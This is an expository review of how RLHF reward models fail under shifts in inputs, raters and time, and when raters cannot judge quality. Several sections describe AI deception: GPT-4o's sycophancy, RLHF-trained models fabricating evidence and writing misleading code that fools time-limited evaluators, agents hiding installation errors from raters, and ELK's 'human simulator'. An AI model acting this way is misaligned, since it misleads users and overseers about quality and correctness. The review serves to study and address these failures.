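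The reward models' match with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the groups varied much less between models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, so the models mostly matched the same groups well. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Yang also tried to steer the models towards a particular group through the prompt, but this did not overcome the bias.

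All the groups in OpinionQA answered the same questions, so differences in the inputs cannot explain why a model fits one group better than another. The result is therefore good evidence that populations differ, but weaker evidence about reward models in use, because people who hold an opinion may not prefer responses that express it. Someone with firm views on immigration may still want an assistant to set out both sides.

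*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports pairwise accuracy by country. A public reward model matched 64.1% of South African participants' choices in PRISM but only 51.6% of Mexican participants' choices, barely better than chance. However, the participants held their own conversations, so the Mexican comparisons may have been harder. Fine-tuning the model on each country's data raised accuracy to 60.9% for Mexico and lowered it to 61.8% for South Africa, while the average over seven countries rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. The gain could come from learning local preferences or from learning what PRISM conversations are like. Fine-tuning on another country's comparisons would have helped separate these two explanations.

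Oh and colleagues also trained only on pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the original reward model. Average accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing. The model had presumably learned to reverse its earlier rankings, most of which people in these countries agreed with. Preferences can therefore differ between countries and still have much in common, and training only on the differences will lose what they share.

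In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used a values survey with nationally representative samples from 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's answers into scenarios, each with one response that fits the answers and one that conflicts with them, producing about 500,000 comparisons. They then used DPO to fine-tune a language model separately for each of five countries and scored each model's advice on nine cultural dimensions from an unrelated study of managers. Fine-tuning reduced the distance from the country's actual profile by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the original model the user's country reduced the distance by only 1.4% to 6.3%.

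When Agarwal and colleagues asked people which of two responses was more typical of their country's values, the probability of picking the fine-tuned model over the original was 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan. In Brazil it was 0.58, which is not significantly different from an even split. These evaluators judged what is typical of their country, which may differ from what they prefer. The experiment also tested language models, not reward models, and used comparisons built to bring out conflicts of values. It shows that such differences exist and that a model can learn some of them, though the fine-tuned models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles. It does not show how often the differences would change a choice between two answers about something like a spreadsheet formula.

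### Later dates and new instructions

The best evidence of change over time comes from Chatbot Arena, where voters can also reject both answers as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracks pairs of unchanged models and finds that voters judged them more harshly month after month for more than a year. Measured changes in the prompts, the interface and how the models were served do not explain the trend. People who started voting later were harsher from their first vote, and returning voters also became harsher. Controlling for the number of votes a person had already cast reduces the estimated monthly rise in harshness among returning voters by only about a fifth, so practice was not the main cause.

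In 2024, voters comparing two answers chose the stronger model's answer about as often at the end of the year as at the start. Standards can rise without changing a pairwise label, because a voter who thinks less of both answers by the same amount still prefers the same one. Much of what looks like changing preferences in ratings of single responses may therefore disappear in comparisons. Preferences could still have changed while the overall rate stayed steady. For example, voters could have come to value brevity more and formatting less, with effects that cancelled out across models.

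*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks for change within individuals. The researchers trained a separate model on each participant's moral choices in one session and tested it on that participant's choices in later sessions. For some participants, the error grew with time in three of the four settings. A high error rate alone could come from people answering at random some of the time, but that error would be the same a day later and a month later. The growing error therefore suggests that the preferences themselves changed.

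Instructions to raters have received less study, although they may be the most common source of sudden change. The coverage view relies on written guidelines to keep raters' judgements constant, but a developer can rewrite them overnight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a cautious answer, which people may prefer where safety is at stake and dislike in casual conversation. If new guidelines change which setting raters are told to imagine, the preferred response can change while the text stays the same. The textbook recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch label drift.

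### The same rater in a different state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress and distress during the work systematically change what raters choose. They add the rater's state $s$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_s(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1 \mid s) - r(x,y_2 \mid s)\big).$$

A reward model that doesn't receive $s$ learns preferences averaged across the raters' states. Suppose 60% of rested raters prefer a measured reply to an upset user over an effusive one, but only 30% of distressed raters do. If a fifth of the labels come from distressed raters, the measured reply is preferred in 54% of comparisons. If half do, it is preferred in only 45%, and the reward model learns the opposite ranking. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the 45% estimate more precise but would not correct it.

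The effects of raters' bad days would mostly average out if those days were independent and pushed choices in no particular direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned about lasting conditions that affect many raters. For example, the same firms may employ people both to screen disturbing material and to rank responses, so strain from one task could carry over into the other. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with much less from preference ranking. They make five testable predictions and plan a pilot study, but report no results, so the hypothesis remains untested. They also plan to look for a distinctive emotional style in public models, but finding one would be weak evidence because many other parts of training affect style.

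### Giving recent labels more weight

If preferences drift, a dataset collected over several years mixes labels from different rules. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, model this with a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward $r(x,a,t)$ for response $a$ to prompt $x$ depends on the time $t$:

$$P(a \succ a' \mid x,t) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,t) - r(x,a',t)\big).$$

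The developers want the reward at the present time $T$, but all their labels are older. Son and colleagues fit the present reward to all of them and give less weight to the older ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i,T) - r(x_i,a_i',T)\big),$$

where $a_i$ is the chosen response, $a_i'$ the rejected one, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $T = 101$, a label from step 100 has a weight of 1, and a label from step 51 has a weight of $0.95^{49}$, or about 0.08. Their method, NS-DPO, applies these weights to DPO.

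Like importance weighting, this method reweights old data, but it uses each label's date instead of its input. It assumes that recent labels are closer to present preferences, but needs no information about how preferences changed. However, it largely ignores old labels that are still valid. For a simple class of policies with a limit on the total drift, Son and colleagues prove that the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ with the number of labels $n$. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many at the usual rate without drift, $n^{-1/2}$.

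Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. In one, they used survey answers from several countries and gradually shifted the preferences from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 steps. NS-DPO was more than 60% accurate on the final country's preferences, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. The experiment used existing differences between countries to simulate change over time and did not track any country's opinions from year to year.

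In another experiment, one public reward model labelled the comparisons before a chosen step and a different one labelled them afterwards. Son and colleagues also varied the share of training pairs on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. When the share was high and the switch came late, NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points. At 70% or below, the two methods did about equally well. A late switch favours NS-DPO because it gives more weight to recent data. With a switch at step 81, only a fifth of the data carries the new labels, but that fifth has about 65% of the total weight. In a third dataset, the labels switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score, which resembles a change of instructions. When the switch was gradual, NS-DPO's advantage was more than 10 points.

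In their experiments with reward models, Son and colleagues assigned comparisons to time steps at random, so the inputs were alike before and after the switch and only the labelling rule changed. These experiments are therefore a counterpart to the overoptimisation experiments, which used a fixed gold model. Son and colleagues' results show that preference shift alone can ruin accuracy, but they do not measure how much preference shift real data contain. The result at 70% also gives the coverage view some support, because it suggests that ordinary training tolerates a good deal of change if it includes enough recent labels.

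### Hedging against unknown preferences

NS-DPO needs some labels that reflect current preferences. Developers who have none can instead train for the worst case within some distance of the data they have. The method that Kim and colleagues propose, DPO-PRO, leaves the prompts and responses alone and varies only the label probability. Let $q$ be the estimated probability that raters prefer the first response. The method trains on the least favourable probability within a certain range of $q$:

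$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $\rho$ sets the size of the range and the sign is whichever raises the loss. With $\rho = 0.1$ and a policy that already favours the first response, a $q$ of 70% becomes about 55%, while a $q$ of 98% becomes about 94%. The policy therefore learns to be less confident about comparisons that divide the raters.

DPO-PRO protects against noise better than against a new population. If the original raters were unanimous, $q$ is 1 and the range has no width, so the method makes no allowance for change, even though another population might unanimously prefer the other response. When each comparison has a single label, treated as certain, DPO-PRO is identical to ordinary DPO.

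Kim and colleagues compared DPO-PRO with ordinary DPO by flipping preferences at random, which is a poor model of a population that disagrees about particular subjects. With GPT-4o-mini as judge and no flips, responses from DPO beat the reference responses 43.8% of the time, and those from the best version of DPO-PRO did so 43.2% of the time. With a flip probability of 60%, these win rates fell to 27.0% and 29.0%. In a second task, models wrote scoring rules for deciding which women in a maternal health programme should get calls from health workers. When the flip probability rose from zero to 30%, DPO's win rate fell from 55.0% to 45.0%, while DPO-PRO's rose from 35.3% to 63.9%. Worse labels should not nearly double a method's win rate, so these results are probably very noisy.

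Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that users' preferences vary with region, demographic group, language and cultural trends. They guard against changes in the whole joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Kim and colleagues object that this also prepares the model for prompts and responses that will practically never occur, which makes training needlessly cautious.

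One of the two versions that Xu and colleagues propose, which measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has a further limitation. Every distribution within such a distance of a finite dataset is a reweighting of the recorded examples. If each comparison has one label, reweighting can change how much that comparison counts but cannot reverse its label. The method can therefore give more weight to a minority whose choices are in the data, but it cannot account for preferences that nobody in the data expressed.

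Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, replace the DPO loss with a regression on differences in reward. Under standard simplifying assumptions, they prove that the squared error of the learned parameters falls in proportion to $1/n$, whereas earlier analyses of robust DPO had given $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also report better results than earlier methods on mixtures of preferences that were absent from training. With the faster rate, developers need less data to hedge against a shift in preferences, but they still have to decide how far, and in which direction, a new population's preferences might differ.

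### Adapting to a new rater from examples

A few labels from the new rater would give that direction. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a model whose input includes some of a person's earlier choices and which predicts the next one without further training. They assume that each type of rater has a linear reward, $\phi(x,y)^\top\theta$, where $\phi$ lists features of the response and $\theta$ gives the weight that type puts on each feature.

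Their main theorem is that such a model can fail on some raters even with unlimited examples. The proof concerns a one-layer linear-attention model, a much simplified form of the network behind language models. This model averages the feature differences, each given a plus or minus sign according to the rater's choice, and applies one fixed linear transformation to the average. The average is a nonlinear function of $\theta$, and in general no single linear transformation can undo that nonlinearity for every rater.

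Suppose, for example, that there is only one feature and the two responses always differ by one unit of it. The average is then $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which is 0.46 for a rater with $\theta = 1$ and 0.91 for a rater with $\theta = 3$. If the fixed multiplier is right for the first rater, the model estimates $\theta$ for the second as 1.96. It predicts that the second rater will pick the response with more of the feature 88% of the time, but the true figure is 95%. The ranking is still correct here, though with several features the distortion can affect rankings too.

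Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from pairwise labels alone as fundamentally impossible, even for expressive architectures, but the theorem does not support so strong a claim. Ordinary logistic regression recovers a linear reward when fitted to enough of the new rater's labels on sufficiently varied pairs. In the example, it would convert a 95% choice rate back into $\theta = 3$ by inverting the logistic function. Adaptation fails because the model applies the same linear step to everyone, not because the labels lack the necessary information.

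Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decision-making, people choose faster when their preference is stronger, and the average choice (with each choice coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average response time equals twice the difference in reward. The linear model can use this ratio without distortion. In simulations, GPT-2, a small language model, correctly predicted 92.5% of choices by familiar types of rater and 69.4% of choices by an unfamiliar type. With response times, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%.

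Sun and colleagues also used real choices that 42 people made between pairs of foods. After 16 examples from an unfamiliar group, accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. The gain may not carry over to assistants, because someone comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading. The response time could then reflect the length of the answers more than the strength of the preference. The researchers concede that response times may be hard to collect reliably. Their theory also averages over several people with identical preferences, whom developers would first have to find.

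### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

Developers can change the labelling rule themselves, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses.

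OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began a full rollback to the earlier version on Monday. Before the release, offline evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response.

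This could have happened without any change in preferences. The new signal gave users' immediate approval more influence, and the trial measured much the same thing, so it was unlikely to reveal that approval was the wrong target. The expert testers judged by a different standard, which included OpenAI's published principles for its models. The episode is only moderate evidence for the preference view because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, made several changes at once and did not estimate how much the thumbs data contributed. Training also changed the responses, so covariate shift may have played a part.

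In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up today and think worse of it a month later. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would let users adjust the model's behaviour, because no single default could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

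## The view that raters' choices stop tracking quality when they cannot judge

On a third view of reward models, raters' mistakes about quality matter more than new inputs or new raters. People choose the response that looks better to them, which on hard tasks may not be the better one. Their choices track the target standard, such as whether a proof is valid, only while they have the knowledge, time and information to check. A user who likes a flattering answer today and regrets it a month later may simply have learned something in between. A comparison is unjudgeable if the available raters cannot reliably tell which response meets the standard.

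The argument for prioritizing this problem is that the usual remedies don't fix it. Developers can fill a gap in coverage by labelling new inputs, and address a difference between populations by asking new people. Neither helps if everyone they could ask would make the same mistake. The problem also grows as language models improve, because people can check less of their output. Reinforcement learning makes it worse by rewarding any error that raters mistake for quality.

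### Two rules that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is the classic statement of the problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A second model, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, but in use the system may find complicated plans that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

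Two reporters would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Wherever people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same loss, so the labels provide no reason to prefer either. If someone tampers with the camera to hide a theft, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

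A reward model could rank responses by whether they are correct or by whether a rater would believe they are correct. The argument assumes that the model has information the raters lack. A reward model that can't tell a valid proof from an invalid one will be unreliable on proofs whichever rule it follows.

Christiano and colleagues worry that the translator could be a more complicated function than the simulator. They still find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the translator, because the predictor already models what is happening. They illustrate the worry with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks single cells, while people think in terms of larger moving objects. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern of every object, but a simulator only has to store how people expect the objects to behave. If the objects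 are large enough, the simulator is simpler, and a training method that favours simple functions would find it. They built this example to show that the method can fail, so it doesn't indicate how often the method would fail.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this view in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider training that depends only on a model's behaviour and doesn't favour one model over another that performs equally well. Such training may produce a model that simulates the evaluation instead of an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. This means the training can't guarantee honesty, but it could still usually produce honest models. Researchers have begun to study whether it does by training models on easy problems and testing them on hard ones. The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal computations.

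### How the gap relates to the two shifts

$P_H(Y \mid X)$ is the raters' labelling rule, and $P_*(Y \mid X)$ is the rule that would follow the target standard. The two are practically equal on comparisons that raters can judge.

Suppose the developers train only on judgeable comparisons. Every label then fits both rules, which differ only outside the training data. Moving to unjudgeable comparisons is a covariate shift whichever rule is the reference, because neither rule has changed. The labels don't determine which rule the reward model has learned, and importance weighting can't either, because the training data contain no examples on which the rules differ.

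Now suppose that raters also label comparisons they cannot judge. If they share a weakness, such as trusting a confident tone, a model can learn the pattern in their errors. Take 1,000 training pairs, of which 900 are judgeable and correctly labelled. On 70 of the other 100, the raters prefer a wrong response because it sounds more confident. A reward model that always ranks the correct response first matches 930 of the labels. A model that reproduces the raters' choices matches all 1,000, although 70 of its rankings are wrong. Training favours the second model, and so does a test on held-out labels from the same raters. If half the comparisons in use are unjudgeable and the raters err on them at the same rate, the second model ranks only 65% of pairs correctly, but its measured accuracy against the raters' labels is still 100%.

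Random errors don't have this effect, because no model can predict them. Christiano and colleagues note that any systematic error gives the human simulator an advantage, and they suggest several ways to limit the damage. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better. They could also train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, or recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter's answers in doubtful cases.

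When raters label comparisons they cannot judge, the difference between $P_H$ and $P_*$ has the mathematical form of a preference shift. But nobody's preferences have changed, and labels from new raters who make the same errors won't reveal the difference.

### Raters with too little time

The best-known experiment is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They were paid more for correct judgements.

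For the reading task, the researchers trained one language model against a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments and another against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They then compared the evaluators' judgements of the models' work before and after reinforcement learning. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

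| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved. In the first setting, the evaluators were wrong more often than chance after the models were trained. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs after it (558 seconds on average, against 540). The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own simple tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual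 correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often.

As far as anyone can tell, the raters applied the same rule throughout, but the responses changed to ones for which that rule is a poor guide to correctness. This covariate shift therefore widened the gap between the raters' choices and the target standard.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since made serious criticisms of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage, and that the language model saw it cut to about 480 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained without that information can't learn to answer correctly, though it can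 still learn to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena setting with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

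Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long text, and that truncation is common in popular training software. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to model hurried raters, but this doesn't explain why the language model should also be unable to read the passage it was answering questions about.

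The human measurements are still some evidence, because the evaluators had the whole passage and accepted more wrong answers after training than before. The criticism mainly undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such answers, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. The repaired run even fits the third view quite well, because once the reward model could check answers against the passage, its scores and the model's accuracy rose together.

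### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also have plenty of time and still lack information. An AI agent may run commands, read web pages and edit files that the person rating it never sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, adapt the Bradley–Terry model to this situation. Let $G$ be the true value of everything the agent did, and $o$ the part that the rater observes. The rater forms a belief $B$ about what happened and judges by the expected value:

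$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o_1] - \mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o_2])\big),$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the rater picks the option they think better.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. A log that doesn't mention the installation could mean that the agent never tried, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose that not trying is worth 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −6. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20% values the silent log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. With $\beta = 1$, this rater chooses the silent log over the visible failure about 94% of the time, and the agent learns to hide its failures. Only a rater who put the chance above two thirds would choose the visible failure more often.

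Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure takes at least one of two forms when each state of the world always produces the same observation. If training on the rater's feedback produces a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy would look worse to the rater, then the learned policy must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both compared with the optimal one. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better while increasing how much the rater overestimates it. In overjustification, it gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it, for example by filling the log with details that the user doesn't want.

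Developers who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for some of this, but not always all of it. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If a rater who sees a success thinks there is a 10% chance that errors were suppressed, developers can learn from the rater's choices only the weighted average of the values the rater places on the two cases. Values of 5 for an honest success and 1 for one with suppressed errors average 4.6, but so do values of 4 and 10, which would make suppressing errors the better choice. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish between these possibilities. In four small simulations, the standard method never found the best policy. A method that was given the rater's true beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

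Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the approach more realistic by assuming that a rater thinks in terms of features, such as "the robot hand grasped the ball", instead of forming probabilities over every possible sequence of events. In an early experiment at OpenAI, evaluators watching a video approved of a simulated hand that was only in front of the ball. A system with information about their beliefs could credit their approval to the grasp they thought they saw instead of to the hand's actual position.

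This works fully only if raters' beliefs vary enough across observations to reveal how much they value each relevant feature. If raters never suspect a hidden error, their choices can't show how much they would mind one. Lang and Forré suggest using language models' internal representations to approximate what raters believe, but their work is theoretical and the suggestion is untested.

### Attempts to get past the raters' limits

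Recent work has also tried to use knowledge that models have and raters lack. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and tells it the quality each time, so that developers can later ask it to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. The paper cites studies that predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is misleading. Wen and colleagues had less success with a similar technique. It was nearly perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but little better than guessing on the programs that had misled their own evaluators.

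The original argument also applies to conditioning on the quality of oversight. A model could learn "ideal evaluator" as someone who knows the truth or as someone who is merely more careful than the best evaluator in training, because both meanings fit the training data.

Developers can avoid the problem on some tasks by not using raters. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards rewards that a program can verify. Both of Wen and colleagues' tasks had reference answers, so a developer today could train on those directly. Creative writing, open-ended questions and many tasks for AI agents have no such check. Yang and colleagues observe that for these tasks, learned reward models and language-model judges still provide only a proxy for what developers want. On tasks at the limit of expert ability, even expert evaluators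 may need a model's help to find the errors.

### Hidden answers and unsettled preferences

Some comparisons that raters can't judge still have a correct answer. Whether a program handles every valid input, for example, doesn't depend on what a rater concludes after ten minutes. Other comparisons may have no correct answer because people have no settled preference. Someone choosing between two drafts of a letter to an estranged brother may know all the relevant facts and still prefer one draft in the morning and the other in the evening.

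Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply sixty years of research on surveys and decisions to raters' choices. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political question months apart, many gave answers that bore little relation to their earlier ones. They seemed to have answered without having an opinion. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one response is clearly better, and expect the most trouble with judgements about values, such as whether a response is harmful.

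In one study, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of raters would flip some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, and that reward models learned the resulting instability with no visible change in standard metrics. Some raters may have missed the swap through inattention, but the result still makes it risky to treat a single choice as a firm preference.

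Asking raters the same question again helps to identify unsettled preferences but does little to reveal hidden answers, because a rater who always trusts a confident tone will make the same mistake next week and look reliable. Giving raters the full passage, more time or better tests should lead them to converge on a hidden answer, but they may stay divided over the letter to the brother.

### Whether a better standard exists

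The target standard for hidden answers is correctness, and the difficulty is practical. When preferences are unsettled, developers face a philosophical choice of standard. They could use informed approval, which is what a person would choose if they knew the relevant facts, or deliberated approval, which is what the person would choose after thinking it over and hearing the arguments.

One objection is that neither standard refers to anything real. In experiments that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, people choose option A over option B and then give B the higher rating. If preferences depend on how people are asked, there may be no further fact about which option they really prefer. Deliberation is also a way of asking, so two equally careful discussions that took the arguments in a different order could lead the same person to opposite conclusions, and nothing would make either conclusion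 the correct one. On this view, the gap between raters' choices and "what they would want on reflection" isn't an error that anyone could measure.

The best reply is that developers can't avoid choosing a procedure by sticking to what raters pick. A quick choice on a rating screen also depends on a procedure, with its own time limit and wording, and is no less arbitrary than a considered one. The objection is also weaker than it seems, because some preferences are more stable than others. Ghafouri and colleagues regard a preference as more genuine if it persists over time, survives rewording and predicts what people do. They would even accept a choice that someone makes in 75% of contexts as a weak preference worth training on, if the variation reflects legitimate considerations rather than, say, the order of the responses. Informed approval is even easier to defend when a preference rests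 on a factual mistake. Someone who prefers a medical answer because they wrongly believe that a drug is safe would usually want to know that it isn't.

Christiano and colleagues try to avoid needing a theory of ideal preferences by restricting their problem to questions whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood the situation. An AI system that answered these honestly could keep people safe while they worked out the harder questions for themselves. For the harder questions, Christiano and colleagues sketch a chain of delegation in which a person chooses whom to trust with a decision, typically themselves a day later, and that person then chooses in the same way. They admit that small errors could accumulate along the chain and that someone could manipulate it unnoticed. They reply that people already rely on such a chain, since everyone's later judgement depends on how they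 choose to live and learn now.

That answer makes delegation no worse than ordinary life, but it doesn't guarantee that the chain ends in a single verdict or supply a label for a reward model that has to rank two letters today. A more practical approach is to give several independent groups the same facts and time to deliberate. If they converge, developers have a defensible standard for that comparison. If they remain split 60 to 40, marking a reward model wrong for ranking either letter first makes little sense, and evaluators would do better to check whether it gives the majority's choice a probability close to 60%.

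## Is preference shift only covariate shift with a missing input?

A reward model that predicts a 60 to 40 split treats each rater's choice as partly random. Someone who knew the raters might predict every choice correctly, for instance because the 60% are nurses and the 40% are patients. If a later pool contains more patients, the split changes even though no nurse or patient has changed their mind. This suggests an objection to distinguishing the two shifts. If rater identity, date and instructions counted as part of the input $X$, a change of raters would be a change in $P(X)$, and preference shift would be covariate shift in an input the model did not receive.

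### Adding the rater to the input

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be who the rater was, the date, the objective the rater was judging by, or a passing lapse of attention. They write $u(a,z)$ for the utility of response $a$ in context $z$, and $D_z$ for the distribution of contexts. The data then show only an average over $z$:

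$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_z}\big[O(a,b,z)\big],$$

where $O(a,b,z)$ is 1 if $u(a,z) > u(b,z)$, 0 if it is smaller, and ½ if the two are equal.

In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. One question is whether users want to hear about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of the customers have low incomes, and that all of them want this information and none of the others do. The labelling rule then gives the information a 20% chance of winning. If the company moves into a district where 80% of students have low incomes, the chance becomes 80%.

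This is a preference shift for a reward model that takes only prompts and responses as input. If the model also takes income as input, the same change is a covariate shift, because students with a given income choose as before. Importance weighting then works too. Low-income students' labels get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the weighted share is 0.2 × 4 × 100% = 80%, which is correct for the new district.

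The general formula is

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(z \mid X)\,P(Y \mid X, z).$$

If the last factor is stable, any change in the labelling rule must come from a change in who judges, when, or how. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves a similar result for data in which values go missing at different rates in training and in use. Adding a marker for each missing value turns the problem into covariate shift, provided that values go missing purely at random or in a way that depends only on variables that are always recorded.

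Hidden context can also change both distributions. For example, a user's country affects what they ask and which answers they like. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out that the relation between inputs and labels is then stable for any given value of the hidden variable, but that this stability isn't visible in the observed data. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rises with the input in every environment, yet a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope.

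The objection is therefore mathematically correct. Whether a change counts as covariate shift or preference shift depends on both what changed in the world and what inputs the model receives. Ordinary reward models receive only a prompt and a response, so a change of raters is a preference shift for them.

### What the new inputs leave unsolved

Reclassifying preference shift as covariate shift doesn't produce any labels. Weighting worked in the example because a fifth of the original customers had low incomes. If none had, calculating the weight would have meant dividing by zero, and the developers would have needed feedback from low-income students, just as they would if the problem were still called preference shift.

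When a kind of rater is absent from the training data, even the claim that the labelling rule has stayed the same is hard to interpret. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes that training data don't determine a labelling rule for inputs outside their support. A measure of how much the rule has changed can therefore take any value there. Dates are the extreme case, because no training label comes from the future. Even the dynamic Bradley–Terry model relies on the assumption that recent preferences resemble current ones.

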